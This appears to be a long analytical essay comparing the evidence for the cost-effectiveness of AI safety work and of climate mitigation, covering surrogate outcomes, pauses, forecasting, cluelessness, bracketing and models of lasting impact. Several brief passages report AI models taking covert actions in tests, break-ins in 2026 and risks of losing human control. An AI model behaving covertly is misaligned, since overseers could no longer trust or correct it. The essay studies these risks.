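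Carlsmith's six steps give another way to convert a better test score into a lower estimate of risk. If a new training method lowered the probability of his third step from 40% to 30%, his overall estimate would fall from 5.1% to 3.8%. But that step concerns how hard it is to build safe systems that people still want to use, and no one has worked out how much its probability should fall when a test score improves.

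Economists tackle a similar problem by predicting long-term effects from short-term ones. A school programme may take decades to affect earnings, but it affects exam results within a year or two. Researchers can use other data to estimate how exam results relate to later earnings, then use that relationship to predict the programme's long-run effect. They call the prediction a surrogate index. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics and found that it tended to underestimate the true effects.

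The trials exposed this error because they eventually measured the outcome that mattered. The rate of covert actions is also a surrogate, but no data include both that rate and catastrophes. Researchers could make more use of intermediate outcomes, for example by checking whether models that do better in tests cause fewer break-ins once companies release them. That would connect the tests to real harm, though not yet to the loss of human control.

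### Regulation and pauses

Researchers know less about the effects of AI regulation than about training methods. If a government required developers to test systems before releasing them, researchers could measure whether companies comply and how many faults the tests uncover. A comparison group like the firms outside a carbon-pricing scheme would be harder to find, because a few companies build the most capable systems and sell the same ones in many countries. A strict law in one large market may change the systems everybody uses, which would be good for safety but would make the law's effect harder to measure.

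The benefit of a pause depends on why AI is dangerous. Suppose that the first system able to overpower humanity has a 5% chance of doing so, whenever it arrives. A one-year pause by itself would delay the danger but leave the risk at 5%. If people use the year to find a way to prevent a tenth of such catastrophes, the risk falls to 4.5%. Suppose instead that AI systems already in use create a 0.5% risk every year, and that a pause means switching them off. A one-year pause would then avoid that year's risk, even if nobody learns anything during it.

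Pauses in AI development can leak as well. If one country stops and its rivals continue, they may build the dangerous system at about the same time as it would have arrived anyway. For carbon dioxide, leakage of 14% leaves 86% of the benefit, because the climate effect depends on total emissions. With AI, a single developer who continues could cancel nearly all of the benefit, or leave the world worse off if that developer is less careful than those who stopped.

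OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the break-ins of 2026. These were two companies' responses to their own incidents, so they are weak evidence of what a general pause would do. Any numerical estimate of the effects of a general pause or of regulation rests mostly on judgement.

### How well people forecast the effects of interventions

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts from a website where people predict the results of social science studies. Results were available for 66 of its 100 projects. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the interventions, but the average forecast was a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and people who were more confident tended to be less accurate.

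Most of those studies were short. In *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), Bernard tested longer forecasts without waiting for years by using seven randomised trials that had already been running for some time. He showed people the early results, usually from about two years in, and asked them to predict the results after five to ten years, which were not yet public. The 511 participants made nearly 26,000 forecasts.

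Academics and experienced forecasters both did better than members of the public. The experienced forecasters also beat the academics on Bernard's preferred measure, which scores the whole range of outcomes a person considers likely, but they were no better than the academics at predicting the single most likely effect. All three groups were overconfident, and neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat simple rules. Neither more detail about the intervention nor advice on how to forecast noticeably improved people's predictions.

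Bernard made the same mistake about his own project. According to Manifund, he was 75% sure that with funding he could recruit 30 experienced forecasters. He recruited fewer and later wrote that he had been significantly overconfident.

In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard asked how fast such forecasts get worse. He used the statistical predictions from his work with Lee and Wang, corrected for their bias, and found that errors grew gradually and roughly in a straight line over 1 to 20 years. He then assumed that, before seeing any prediction, we should expect an intervention to have no effect on average. If our uncertainty about the effect has variance $V_0$, and a prediction $t$ years ahead has error variance $V(t)$, our best estimate is

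$$\text{estimate} = \frac{V_0}{V_0 + V(t)} \times \text{prediction}$$

As a prediction's error variance grows, its weight falls from almost 100% towards zero, reaching 10% when the error variance is nine times $V_0$ and 1% when it is 99 times $V_0$. If the error variance grows linearly from near zero, the weight therefore takes about 11 times as long to fall to 1% as to 10%. Rethink Priorities gives two versions of the result for Bernard's preferred case. In one, the weight falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168 years. In the other, it takes 1,600 and 18,000 years.

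These dates are much less certain than the finding for the first 20 years. Bernard stresses that the results vary enormously if the errors don't grow in a straight line, and a curve would be hard to detect in his data. The data also come from programmes in poor countries, where earlier trials give some idea of what to expect. For longtermists, the slow growth of error over 20 years is mildly encouraging, since many AI interventions are supposed to work within that time. But nobody has run even a short trial in which existential catastrophe was the outcome measured.

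### What a million dollars might achieve

Some researchers have nevertheless estimated how much spending lowers existential risk. Tarsney treats this as a question of tractability, meaning how much an action can raise the probability of a better outcome. He separates two reasons for doubting that we can improve the far future. Perhaps nothing we could do would make much difference, or perhaps some actions would but we cannot tell which. He finds the second more plausible, because someone who knew the true chances of every outcome could write instructions for the most powerful people alive and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow the instructions.

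He also argues that general doubts about whether anyone can change the world apply as much to charities that help people now as to longtermist ones. That is true of general doubts, but researchers have tested malaria nets in randomised trials, so doubts specific to AI safety remain.

For his own estimate, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by at least one percentage point if it worked on nothing else. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in $10^{16}$ hours over that time. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours, so if every hour contributes equally, it raises the chance of survival by

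$$0.01 \times \frac{2 \times 10^4}{10^{16}} = 2 \times 10^{-14}$$

or two in 100 trillion. Tarsney considers this far too pessimistic, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the last, and work done today can prevent disasters in any of the next 1,000 years. He chose it to make things hard for longtermism.

For comparison, Tarsney converts two published estimates into the same terms. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) thought that spending $250 billion on biosecurity could cut the risk of extinction from biotechnology this century by at least 1% in relative terms. They put the risk itself between 1.6 in a million and 2%. Todd (2017) estimated that $100 billion could cut the total risk of extinction by one percentage point, for instance from 4% to 3%. The table adds the figure that follows from Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI.

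| Estimate | Risk it concerns | Fall in probability per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsney | Existential risk in general, over 1,000 years | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, lowest risk | Extinction from biotechnology, over 100 years | $6.4 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest risk | Extinction from biotechnology, over 100 years | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Existential catastrophe from AI, over 100 years | $10^{-8}$ |
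| Todd | Extinction in general | $10^{-7}$ |

The highest of these figures is five million times the lowest. Tarsney warns against taking any of them too seriously. Part of the spread comes from comparing different risks over different periods, and part from Tarsney's deliberate pessimism. Only Greaves and MacAskill's figure is about AI alone, so the spread does not measure anyone's uncertainty about AI safety.

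The figure for AI is less certain than it looks. It rises to between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ if we use the experts' higher estimates of the risk. These figures also assume that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. No measurement rules out that it would prevent only 0.01%, which would make each figure 100 times too high.

### Comparing the two spreads

For a fair comparison with the factor of five million, the climate estimate also has to start from $1 million and include the human steps. The IPCC's range for warming per tonne, which covers a factor of only 2.3, leaves those out. If avoiding a tonne at home costs between $10 and $200, depending on the policy, $1 million avoids 5,000 to 100,000 tonnes. Allowing for leakage leaves 3,750 to 95,000 tonnes worldwide, which prevents between 1 and 60 billionths of a degree of warming.

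That is already a factor of about 60. The widest range of published estimates given earlier puts the harm from each tonne at between $26 and $1,800. At those values, the avoided harm is worth between about $100,000 and $170 million, a factor of about 1,750. Money spent on worthless credits avoids no harm.

These results are in degrees or dollars, while the estimates of existential risk are in probabilities. A dollar value for avoided warming includes a judgement about how bad the harm is. To include such a judgement for existential risk, we would have to multiply the probability by something like the number of future lives at stake. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of that number run from $10^{14}$ to $10^{24}$, which would widen the range by a factor of ten billion. The climate range also assumes that the steps all come out at their worst or all at their best, so it is wider than we should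 expect.

The range of estimates is still far narrower for climate than for AI when effects are measured in degrees of warming and probabilities of catastrophe, before anyone puts a value on them. The most uncertain step in the climate estimate is the assumed cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions, which economists can check by evaluating more policies. For AI, researchers can measure what a safety method costs and how it changes a model's behaviour, but they still have to guess what share of catastrophes it would prevent.

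## Unknown side effects and the sign of an action's total effect

Money spent on cutting emissions also changes energy prices, jobs and trade, and money spent on AI safety also changes which systems companies build and how fast. Estimates of avoided warming or averted catastrophes leave out most of these side effects. If the side effects are bad enough, an intervention can do more harm than good even when it achieves what its donors intended. Philosophers call people clueless about an action when they have no adequate grounds for judging whether its total effects are good or bad.

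### Lenman's argument

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are in this position nearly all the time, because an action's consequences continue far beyond what anyone can foresee. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives the example of Johann Kühberger, a music director at Passau cathedral, who told his successor that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

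Much smaller acts can also have consequences on that scale. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both people's journeys, so they delay or speed up others by a few seconds. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child and its descendants do then depends on the decision to help. These effects are likely to matter far more than the old lady's safe crossing.

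Some philosophers have hoped that an act's effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on the act is likely to grow with each generation. Others have hoped that the good and bad effects cancel out. But if $n$ independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of their sum is

$$E|S_n| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

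which grows with $n$. For a million effects, it is about 800 units. If the safe crossing is worth one unit, helping turns out better than walking past in only 50.04% of cases.

### Unknown effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves accepts that we can't know which act will turn out better, but argues that we don't need to, because we can choose by expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. We should give both stories equal credence, so they make no difference to which act has the higher expected value. Helping is still worth one unit in expectation, even though the actual total will probably be hundreds of units above or below zero.

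This reply uses the principle of indifference, according to which we should give possibilities equal credence when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and many philosophers agree with him because it can produce contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know only that each cover has a single colour. The probability of red is one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if we list ten colours. The two researchers ran into the same problem when they were neutral about different quantities and so gave probabilities of 56% and 11% for a climate sensitivity above 5°C.

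Greaves grants that the principle fails as a universal rule, but she thinks giving up all such reasoning would be an overreaction, since we could then draw no conclusions from medical trials. In the case of the old lady, the two stories match in every detail except which act comes first, so we face no awkward choice about how to divide the possibilities. She calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. If she is right, climate ministers and AI researchers don't have to worry that their work will change who happens to meet whom.

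### Reasons on both sides

In other cases, we have some reason to think that one action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than the alternative's, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and gives the example of malaria nets. Charity evaluators count the children that the nets save, but saving children also affects the size of the population. The children and their descendants add to it, while parents may have fewer children once they expect more of them to survive. If the population does grow, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign funding of health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it themselves.

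Unlike the two stories about the old lady, the arguments for and against a larger population are not symmetrical. One side may rely on evidence about soil and water, for example, and the other on evidence about invention. No plausible principle requires us to give a claim a 50% probability whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks. But even if the boundary is blurred, the old lady and the malaria nets seem to be on different sides of it. We have no idea how helping her might affect the number of dictators, but demographers have studied how child mortality affects births.

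### A range of credences

Someone with conflicting evidence may have no single probability in mind. Philosophers often represent such a person's beliefs with a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use invented numbers to apply this idea to a choice that Mogensen discusses. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children.

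The nets are worth 10 units to the child they save, and the treat is worth 1 unit to the child who gets it. The future is worth 50 units if natural resources last and −100 if they run out. The probability that they run out is 30% if the donor pays for the treat. If the donor pays for nets, population growth may raise it, and all the donor can say is that it lies between 30% and 80%. The expected values are

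$$EV(\text{treat}) = 1 + 0.7 \times 50 - 0.3 \times 100 = 6$$

$$EV(\text{nets}) = 10 + 50(1-p) - 100p = 60 - 150p$$

where $p$ is the probability that resources run out if the donor chooses nets. The nets are therefore worth anything from −60 to 15. They are the better choice if $p$ is below 36% and the worse one if it is above, and the donor's range includes both.

The options are not equally good, because if they were, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. Even if the nets saved twice as many children, the break-even probability would rise only from 36% to about 43%, still well inside the range. For the nets to be better at every probability in the range, their direct benefit would have to exceed 76 units, instead of 10.

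Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either of two real charities, one that provides malaria nets and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. In 2018, GiveWell estimated that it cost between $757 and $3,197 to do as much good through nets as by saving a young child's life, while an average wish cost about $7,500. Mogensen does not dispute these figures, but argues that they cover a small part of what the donations do. His conclusion also depends on a permissive rule for choosing with imprecise credences, which he considers plausible but not proven.

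A donor could avoid the problem by settling on one probability. At 35%, the nets are the better choice, by 7.5 to 6, and at 37% they are the worse one, by 4.5 to 6. Hardly anyone could point to evidence for one figure over the other, so the donor's choice of charity would depend on an arbitrary choice between them. Greaves still allows that this may be the right response. She points out that people face the same kind of conflicting reasons when choosing a job or deciding whether to have children, and most use their judgement and move on.

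### Whether mitigation escapes

Greaves says that governments face complex cluelessness in every large decision, such as whether to go to war or to raise taxes for schools. Climate mitigation is another such decision. Rennert and colleagues attribute almost half of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide to temperature-related deaths. Much of the benefit of mitigation therefore comes from preventing deaths, so anyone who doubts the value of malaria nets because of their effect on population should also doubt the value of mitigation for the same reason.

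Climate mitigation may also have conflicting economic effects. A carbon tax raises the price of energy and may slow growth in poor countries, but subsidies that make solar power cheap may speed it up. Faster growth pays for hospitals and flood defences, but it may also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Lower demand for oil may remove a cause of war, or it may bankrupt governments that depend on oil revenue and set off civil wars. These effects could shape politics for centuries, and nobody knows how to calculate their total effect.

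A rough calculation shows how small an effect on human survival would be enough to outweigh the benefits that economists count. Keeping a million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air is worth about $185 million on Rennert and colleagues' estimate. If we value a life at $10 million, that equals 18.5 lives. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the number of future lives is $10^{14}$. The whole benefit would therefore disappear if the policy raised the probability of extinction by

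$$\frac{18.5}{10^{14}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-13}$$

or two in ten trillion. No one can rule out an effect of that size in either direction.

Defenders of mitigation can reply that it keeps the climate close to one people have already lived in, so it should produce fewer surprises than letting the planet warm. This is a good reason to expect mitigation to be better for harvests and coastlines, but a weaker reason to expect better politics or safer technology. Mitigation requires changing the whole world's energy supply, which could affect both in unexpected ways. Continued emissions would also have unknown distant effects, so cluelessness gives us no more reason to do nothing than to act.

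Few people feel clueless about climate mitigation, mainly because the usual arguments for it give little weight to the distant future. Economists heavily discount distant effects. Other supporters point to people alive now, or to a duty not to harm others, which doesn't depend on the sum of all consequences. These may be good reasons to cut emissions, but they don't show that anyone can estimate mitigation's total effect. Someone who wants to protect people alive today from an AI disaster can also leave out the distant future, but a longtermist can't leave it out for either climate or AI.

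### How AI safety work could do harm

AI safety work may increase the risks it is supposed to reduce. A training method that stops a system from ignoring instructions also makes it a better product, so it may attract investment and lead to more dangerous systems sooner. Faster development would leave less time to make those systems safe. But if careful developers stay ahead of careless ones, the same method may mean that the first very powerful system is safe.

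Reliable control of AI also gives more power to whoever has it. An AI system that always obeyed its owners would not threaten them, but they could use it against everyone else. Strict licensing rules might keep reckless companies out but leave a few companies or governments in charge of the technology. A world dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, so a safety measure could lower one existential risk and raise another.

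Other attempts to prevent catastrophes have similar problems. Kollin and colleagues cite the philosopher Friederich, who points out that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone make a biological weapon. People who want to cause harm can also learn how from publicity about a catastrophic risk.

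The huge number of future lives magnifies the harm if such work backfires as much as the benefit if it succeeds, so it does not settle whether the work is worthwhile. Suppose that $100 of AI safety work saves a trillion lives in expectation if it works as intended, as on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, and loses a trillion if it backfires. A 51% chance that it works and a 49% chance that it backfires give an expected gain of 20 billion lives, and swapping the two chances gives an expected loss of the same size. On their restricted estimate of 100 lives per $100, the expected gain or loss is two lives, still far more than the 0.025 lives saved by nets. Someone whose credence that the work helps ranges from 45% to 70% cannot say whether to fund it or pay to stop it.

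This example is too pessimistic for some kinds of safety work. Training has measurably reduced covert actions by models, and such training is probably more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. It is less clear whether the total effect is good for campaigns and laws that change who builds AI and how fast, because their side effects may be as large as their intended effects.

### Whether humanity's survival would be good

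If safety work makes humanity more likely to survive, longtermists usually assume that this is enormously good, because the future would contain vast numbers of people with good lives. Kruus (2025) questions this assumption in *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that has not passed peer review. The calculations he examines require lives to be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years, but he argues that forecasts of technology, the economy, population and climate become unreliable within decades or after about a century.

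There are reasons for optimism. People live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infections, and more people have clean water and enough food. Many societies now give moral weight to groups they once ignored. But Kruus notes that if we count animal suffering, the world may not have improved at all. Future people might also create enormous numbers of conscious computer programs, and nobody knows how they would fare.

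Kruus argues that if we know nothing about how good the distant future will be, good and bad futures balance in expectation, and reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. If we are only partly ignorant, he says, which is more cost-effective depends on how many future people we expect. But even if we know nothing about later centuries, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that AI safety work is more cost-effective than bed nets for its first-century benefits alone, provided the risk is 1% or more.

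The assumption that good and bad futures balance is also doubtful because, as Greaves argued about population, the arguments on each side are not symmetrical. People try to make their own lives go well, and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, which is some reason for optimism. But people have often tolerated the suffering of others when it was profitable. If a bad future would be twice as bad as a good one would be good, survival has a positive expected value only if the chance of a good future is above two thirds. If our credence in a good future ranges from 60% to 90%, the expected value of survival could be positive or negative.

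Someone with these doubts can still want to prevent an AI catastrophe, since it might kill everyone now alive. The doubts also apply to climate mitigation to the extent that it makes humanity more likely to survive. They most weaken the longtermist argument for AI safety, because nearly all the benefit in that argument consists of future lives.

### Does cluelessness favour longtermism?

In a talk that Masrani quotes, Greaves tentatively concludes that "considerations of cluelessness favour longtermism rather than undermining it". Most of the value of malaria nets comes from distant effects that we are clueless about. A donor who wants to do good on the whole should therefore look for interventions whose distant effects are easier to judge. Lowering the chance of premature extinction even slightly seems to be one of these, given how much value the future could hold.

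Greaves suggests finding interventions with the right property by looking at what people fund once they are convinced of longtermism. Masrani calls this circular, and concludes that longtermism gets us out of cluelessness only because longtermists believe that it does. He says he looked for a better argument in her talk and her paper and did not find one. He notes that his quotation of the main passage is heavily edited.

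Masrani also thinks Greaves expects too much of evidence. A randomised trial can refute the theory that ginger sweets cure headaches, but no trial can reveal all the consequences of a headache cure for the rest of time, and he sees no reason to worry about this. He is right about what trials can show. But anyone who buys malaria nets to do good overall assumes that the unmeasured effects don't outweigh the measured ones, and Masrani gives no argument for that assumption.

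The best reply to the charge of circularity is that some events have lasting and fairly predictable results. If humanity dies out, we know there will be no human lives afterwards, good or bad. People who reject longtermism can accept this. Tarsney and others therefore look for ways to influence events that would lock the future into one state or another. In this version of the argument, the list of projects that longtermists fund is only a source of possible ways to do this.

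The reply removes the circularity, but Kollin and colleagues object that even if we knew the value of a locked-in state, we might not know whether an action makes that state more or less likely. Greaves and MacAskill answered a version of this worry by saying that no reasonable range of credences would include one on which AI safety work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident, given how easily such work can backfire. Greaves and MacAskill's answer would be convincing if the only doubt were how much the work helps, but it does not address whether the work helps or harms. Resolving that doubt requires evidence about particular projects.

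### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far we have assumed that the donor can list all the possible outcomes, but in practice we know that we have failed to think of some of them. Greaves and MacAskill themselves mention that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have fought to spread Christianity, because it would not have occurred to them that science would matter more.

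Decision theorists sometimes handle this by adding one more outcome, the catchall, which stands for everything that nobody has thought of. It needs a probability and a value like any other outcome. Suppose that an action is worth 10 units across the outcomes we have considered, and that we give the catchall a probability of 20%. The expected value is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2v = 8 + 0.2v$$

where $v$ is the action's average value across the outcomes we have missed. The action does more harm than good if $v$ is below −40. Since we can't describe those outcomes, it is hard to see how we could tell.

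The philosopher Roussos argued in 2021 that this kind of unawareness should make our credences about the distant future very imprecise. Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, has since developed the objection at length. He argues that we can't assume the missing outcomes cancel, as the stories about the old lady do, because the considerations we have thought of are not a random sample of those that matter. New technologies have often done unexpected harm, which suggests that the missing outcomes of an ambitious project are worse than average. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, which suggests the opposite.

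A planner might estimate $v$ from how similar projects turned out. This may help with the near-term effects of mitigation, since governments have regulated pollution and energy for a long time. They have learned, for example, that closing coal plants also removes particles that cool the planet. AI safety has a much shorter record, and some of the most important facts about future systems may involve concepts that nobody has yet. Neither field has any record of how similar projects turned out over thousands of years.

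The argument is still unsettled. In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for essays criticising the case for cluelessness. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 entries and that Elliott Thornley won with a challenge to the argument from unawareness. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, all of whom had helped to develop the problem. They decided not to award a separate prize of up to $50,000.

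### Setting aside the unknown effects

Most people would choose the malaria nets over the treat without thinking about resource depletion centuries from now. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this habit into a theory, which they call bracketing. In its simpler form, we set aside everyone for whom we are clueless about which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. In the donation example, we set aside future generations. That leaves 10 units for the child with the net against 1 unit for the child with the treat, so the donor should choose the nets.

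This form can lead us to choose a much worse option. Suppose someone will toss a coin, and we have no idea how it is weighted. Option A gives Ann 1 unit, and gives 10 units to Ben on heads or to Cara on tails. Option B gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 units to Cara on heads or to Ben on tails. We can't tell which option is better for Ben or for Cara, because that depends on the coin. If we therefore set both of them aside and consider only Ann, we will choose A, even though B is certain to produce 20 units in total and A only 11.

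Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a second form, in which we look for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear and choose what is best for those groups. Ann, Ben and Cara together are such a group, and B is clearly better for them. In the donation example, the largest such group contains the two children, so the donor still chooses nets. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), which shared second place in the competition, supports the simpler form as a person-centred response to cluelessness.

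Both forms can rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking one trade at a time could end up with something plainly worse than what they started with. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues have people choose a whole plan at the outset and rule out any plan with that outcome. They admit that their version may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information when it obviously should.

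The philosopher Brian Hedden has made a more basic objection to rules of this kind. Being unable to say which option is better for future people doesn't make the options equally good for them, so a clear benefit to a child today can't act as a tie-breaker. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that effects we cannot judge still have to count. That is fair, but their defence is mainly that bracketing gives intuitive answers in cases like the malaria nets, which gives people who don't share the intuition little reason to ignore effects that might be catastrophic.

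The result also depends on how we divide up the people affected. Our actions change who will be born, so Kollin and colleagues suggest that we might count regions of space and time instead of individuals. But if one region is a country over a whole century, it combines the clear benefit to a child with a net and the unclear effects of population growth on everyone else there, so we would have to set the child aside as well. With smaller regions the child counts again, but the theory gives no rule for how small they should be.

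### What bracketing implies for mitigation and AI safety

Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing favours helping people in the near future, since we are generally more clueless about later generations, but they do not claim that nearer effects are always clearer. Bracketing therefore differs from discounting, which gives an effect less weight because it is distant, however well we understand it.

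For mitigation, bracketing supports policies whose clear benefits this century, such as fewer deaths from heat and smaller losses to farmers, exceed their clear costs, including higher energy bills. The government can't count avoided damage in 2300 unless it can say that the policy will leave people then better off overall, after including its effects on growth, war and everything else. Bracketing preserves the ordinary case for cutting emissions but leaves out some of the benefits that economists include in the social cost of carbon.

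Bracketing can still support work on AI safety. If a catastrophe could happen within decades, its victims would include most people alive today, among them the children who sleep under malaria nets. A project that clearly lowers that risk is clearly good for these people, and if the risk is several per cent, it might save more of them per dollar than nets do. But if we can't tell whether the project raises or lowers the risk, we are clueless about its effect on them. Bracketing would then set them aside too and give us no reason to fund the project.

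A donor who accepts bracketing should therefore ask whether each AI safety project lowers the risk to people now alive. Tests on current systems provide some evidence about whether training methods do, but very little about whether a pause or a licensing law would. The evidence for climate mitigation is stronger, because less carbon dioxide means less warming as a matter of physics, and researchers have found that most carbon prices reduce emissions.

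## How long the effects of an action last

An action that clearly helps may not help for long. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figures, AI safety work does more good than malaria nets only if its benefit lasts more than about 250 years. Duration also matters for climate mitigation, because keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air does less good if someone later finds a cheap way to remove it.

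### Four conditions for a lasting improvement

Tarsney studies actions that are meant to put the world into a better state and keep it there, such as preventing a catastrophe or winning legal protection for some group. The expected value of such an action depends on four conditions:

1. Importance: the target state is much better than its opposite.
2. Tractability: we can noticeably raise the probability of reaching it.
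3. Persistence: once the world is in the target state, it tends to stay there.
4. Complement persistence: if the world had ended up in the opposite state, it would have tended to stay there too.

Someone who buries a rustproof box deep underground can be fairly sure it will still be there in a million years and would not be there otherwise. The box meets every condition except importance. A good law that nobody ever repeals fails the fourth condition if parliament would have passed it two years later anyway.

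Suppose that each year there is a probability $a$ that parliament repeals the law, and a probability $b$ that it would have passed the law by then if the first attempt had failed. For small $a$ and $b$, the difference that the first vote makes to the probability of having the law after $t$ years is

$$D(t) = e^{-(a+b)t}$$

If $a$ is 1% and $b$ is 4%, the law lasts 100 years on average, but the difference the vote makes lasts only about 20. People who judge an achievement by how long it has lasted therefore tend to overrate its effect.

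We may fail to make improvements last because we lack the power or because we don't know how. For example, a constitution might survive for thousands of years if it were strong enough to resist bad rulers and flexible enough to adapt, but perhaps nobody knows the right combination.

Tarsney thinks that we are limited mainly by a lack of knowledge, not a lack of power, since someone who knew the true chance of every outcome could do a great deal for the far future. If he's right, research is more valuable, because it could give us knowledge more easily than power. This doesn't change what we should do today, because we have to act on the probabilities that our own evidence supports.

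### A model of a future on Earth

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the probability that humanity survives the next 1,000 years. He counts only the benefits of this work that come after those 1,000 years, which is unfavourable to longtermism.

The benefit lasts until a nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether the intervention succeeded. One kind destroys the civilisation that the intervention saved. The other kind produces a civilisation where there would have been none, for instance because another intelligent species evolves on Earth. If such events happen at a constant rate $r$ per year, the probability of avoiding one for $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$. In what Tarsney calls the steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and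 each year is worth the same, so the expected value of the intervention is

$$EV = p\,v\int_0^{T} e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{p\,v}{r}\left(1 - e^{-rT}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the increase in the probability of surviving the first 1,000 years, $v$ is the value of one year of civilisation, and $T$ is the time until the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

For $p$, Tarsney uses his deliberately pessimistic $2 \times 10^{-14}$. He sets $v$ at six billion years of healthy life per calendar year, roughly the present level, and $T$ at 500 million years. Suppose there is one nullifying event every million years on average, so that $r = 10^{-6}$. The bracket is then almost exactly 1, and

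$$EV = \frac{2 \times 10^{-14} \times 6 \times 10^{9}}{10^{-6}} = 120$$

years of healthy life. The health programmes do more than 80 times as much good. Even if no nullifying event ever happened, the longtermist option would provide only 60,000 years of healthy life, six times as much as the health programmes. The two options break even when $r$ is about 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding. The chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it even if humanity faced no dangers at all.

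The threshold depends heavily on $p$ and $v$. Tarsney also considers a $p$ of $10^{-10}$ and a future in which the solar system supports 100 times as much value as today, through more people or better lives. Those changes multiply the longtermist option's expected value by 500,000, making it the better option if $r$ is below about 0.006 a year, or one event every 170 years. For comparison, the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% existential risk this century, the highest Tarsney found in the academic literature, is equivalent to about 0.007 a year.

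Greaves and MacAskill imply that each $1 million spent on AI safety reduces risk by $10^{-8}$. This gives the same threshold of 0.006 without any growth in value, provided that we start counting at the end of this century instead of in 1,000 years. The case for AI safety work on an Earth-bound future can therefore hold under quite pessimistic assumptions about persistence, but only if that guess about tractability is roughly right.

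### A model with space settlement

In Tarsney's other model, humanity starts to settle other stars in 1,000 years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach then grows with the cube of time. He assumes that each star supports 300 million people on average. The expected value becomes

$$EV = p\int_0^{T} \left(v + v_s\, n(t)\right) e^{-rt}\,dt$$

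where $v_s$ is the value per star each year and $n(t)$ is the number of stars settled by time $t$. For values of $r$ near the threshold, nearly all the value comes from stars in the Milky Way, and since the integral of $t^3 e^{-rt}$ is $6/r^4$, the formula reduces to roughly

$$EV \approx \frac{3.3 \times 10^{-12}}{r^4}$$

years of healthy life. Making nullifying events ten times rarer therefore multiplies the expected value by about 10,000. With the pessimistic $p$, the longtermist option wins if $r$ is below about 0.000135.

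| Assumptions | Longtermist option wins if $r$ is below | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only, cautious inputs | 0.000000012 a year | 83 million years |
| Space settlement, cautious inputs | 0.000135 a year | 7,400 years |
| Earth only, less cautious inputs | 0.006 a year | 170 years |

At the threshold for space settlement, 99% of the expected value comes within about 75,000 years. Tarsney concludes that longtermists may have reason to think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. Delaying settlement by another 500 years would lower the threshold only to 0.000133.

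The assumption that people will spread steadily through the galaxy is much less secure. In an appendix to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that demographers expect the human population to shrink, and that people would have to be aggressively focused on expansion to set out in every direction for many centuries. In a forum discussion of such objections, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility may not last, because people who want more children will form a growing share of the population. He added that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, and that no group clearly opposes this. These are reasons to think a huge future population is possible, but they don't establish how likely it is.

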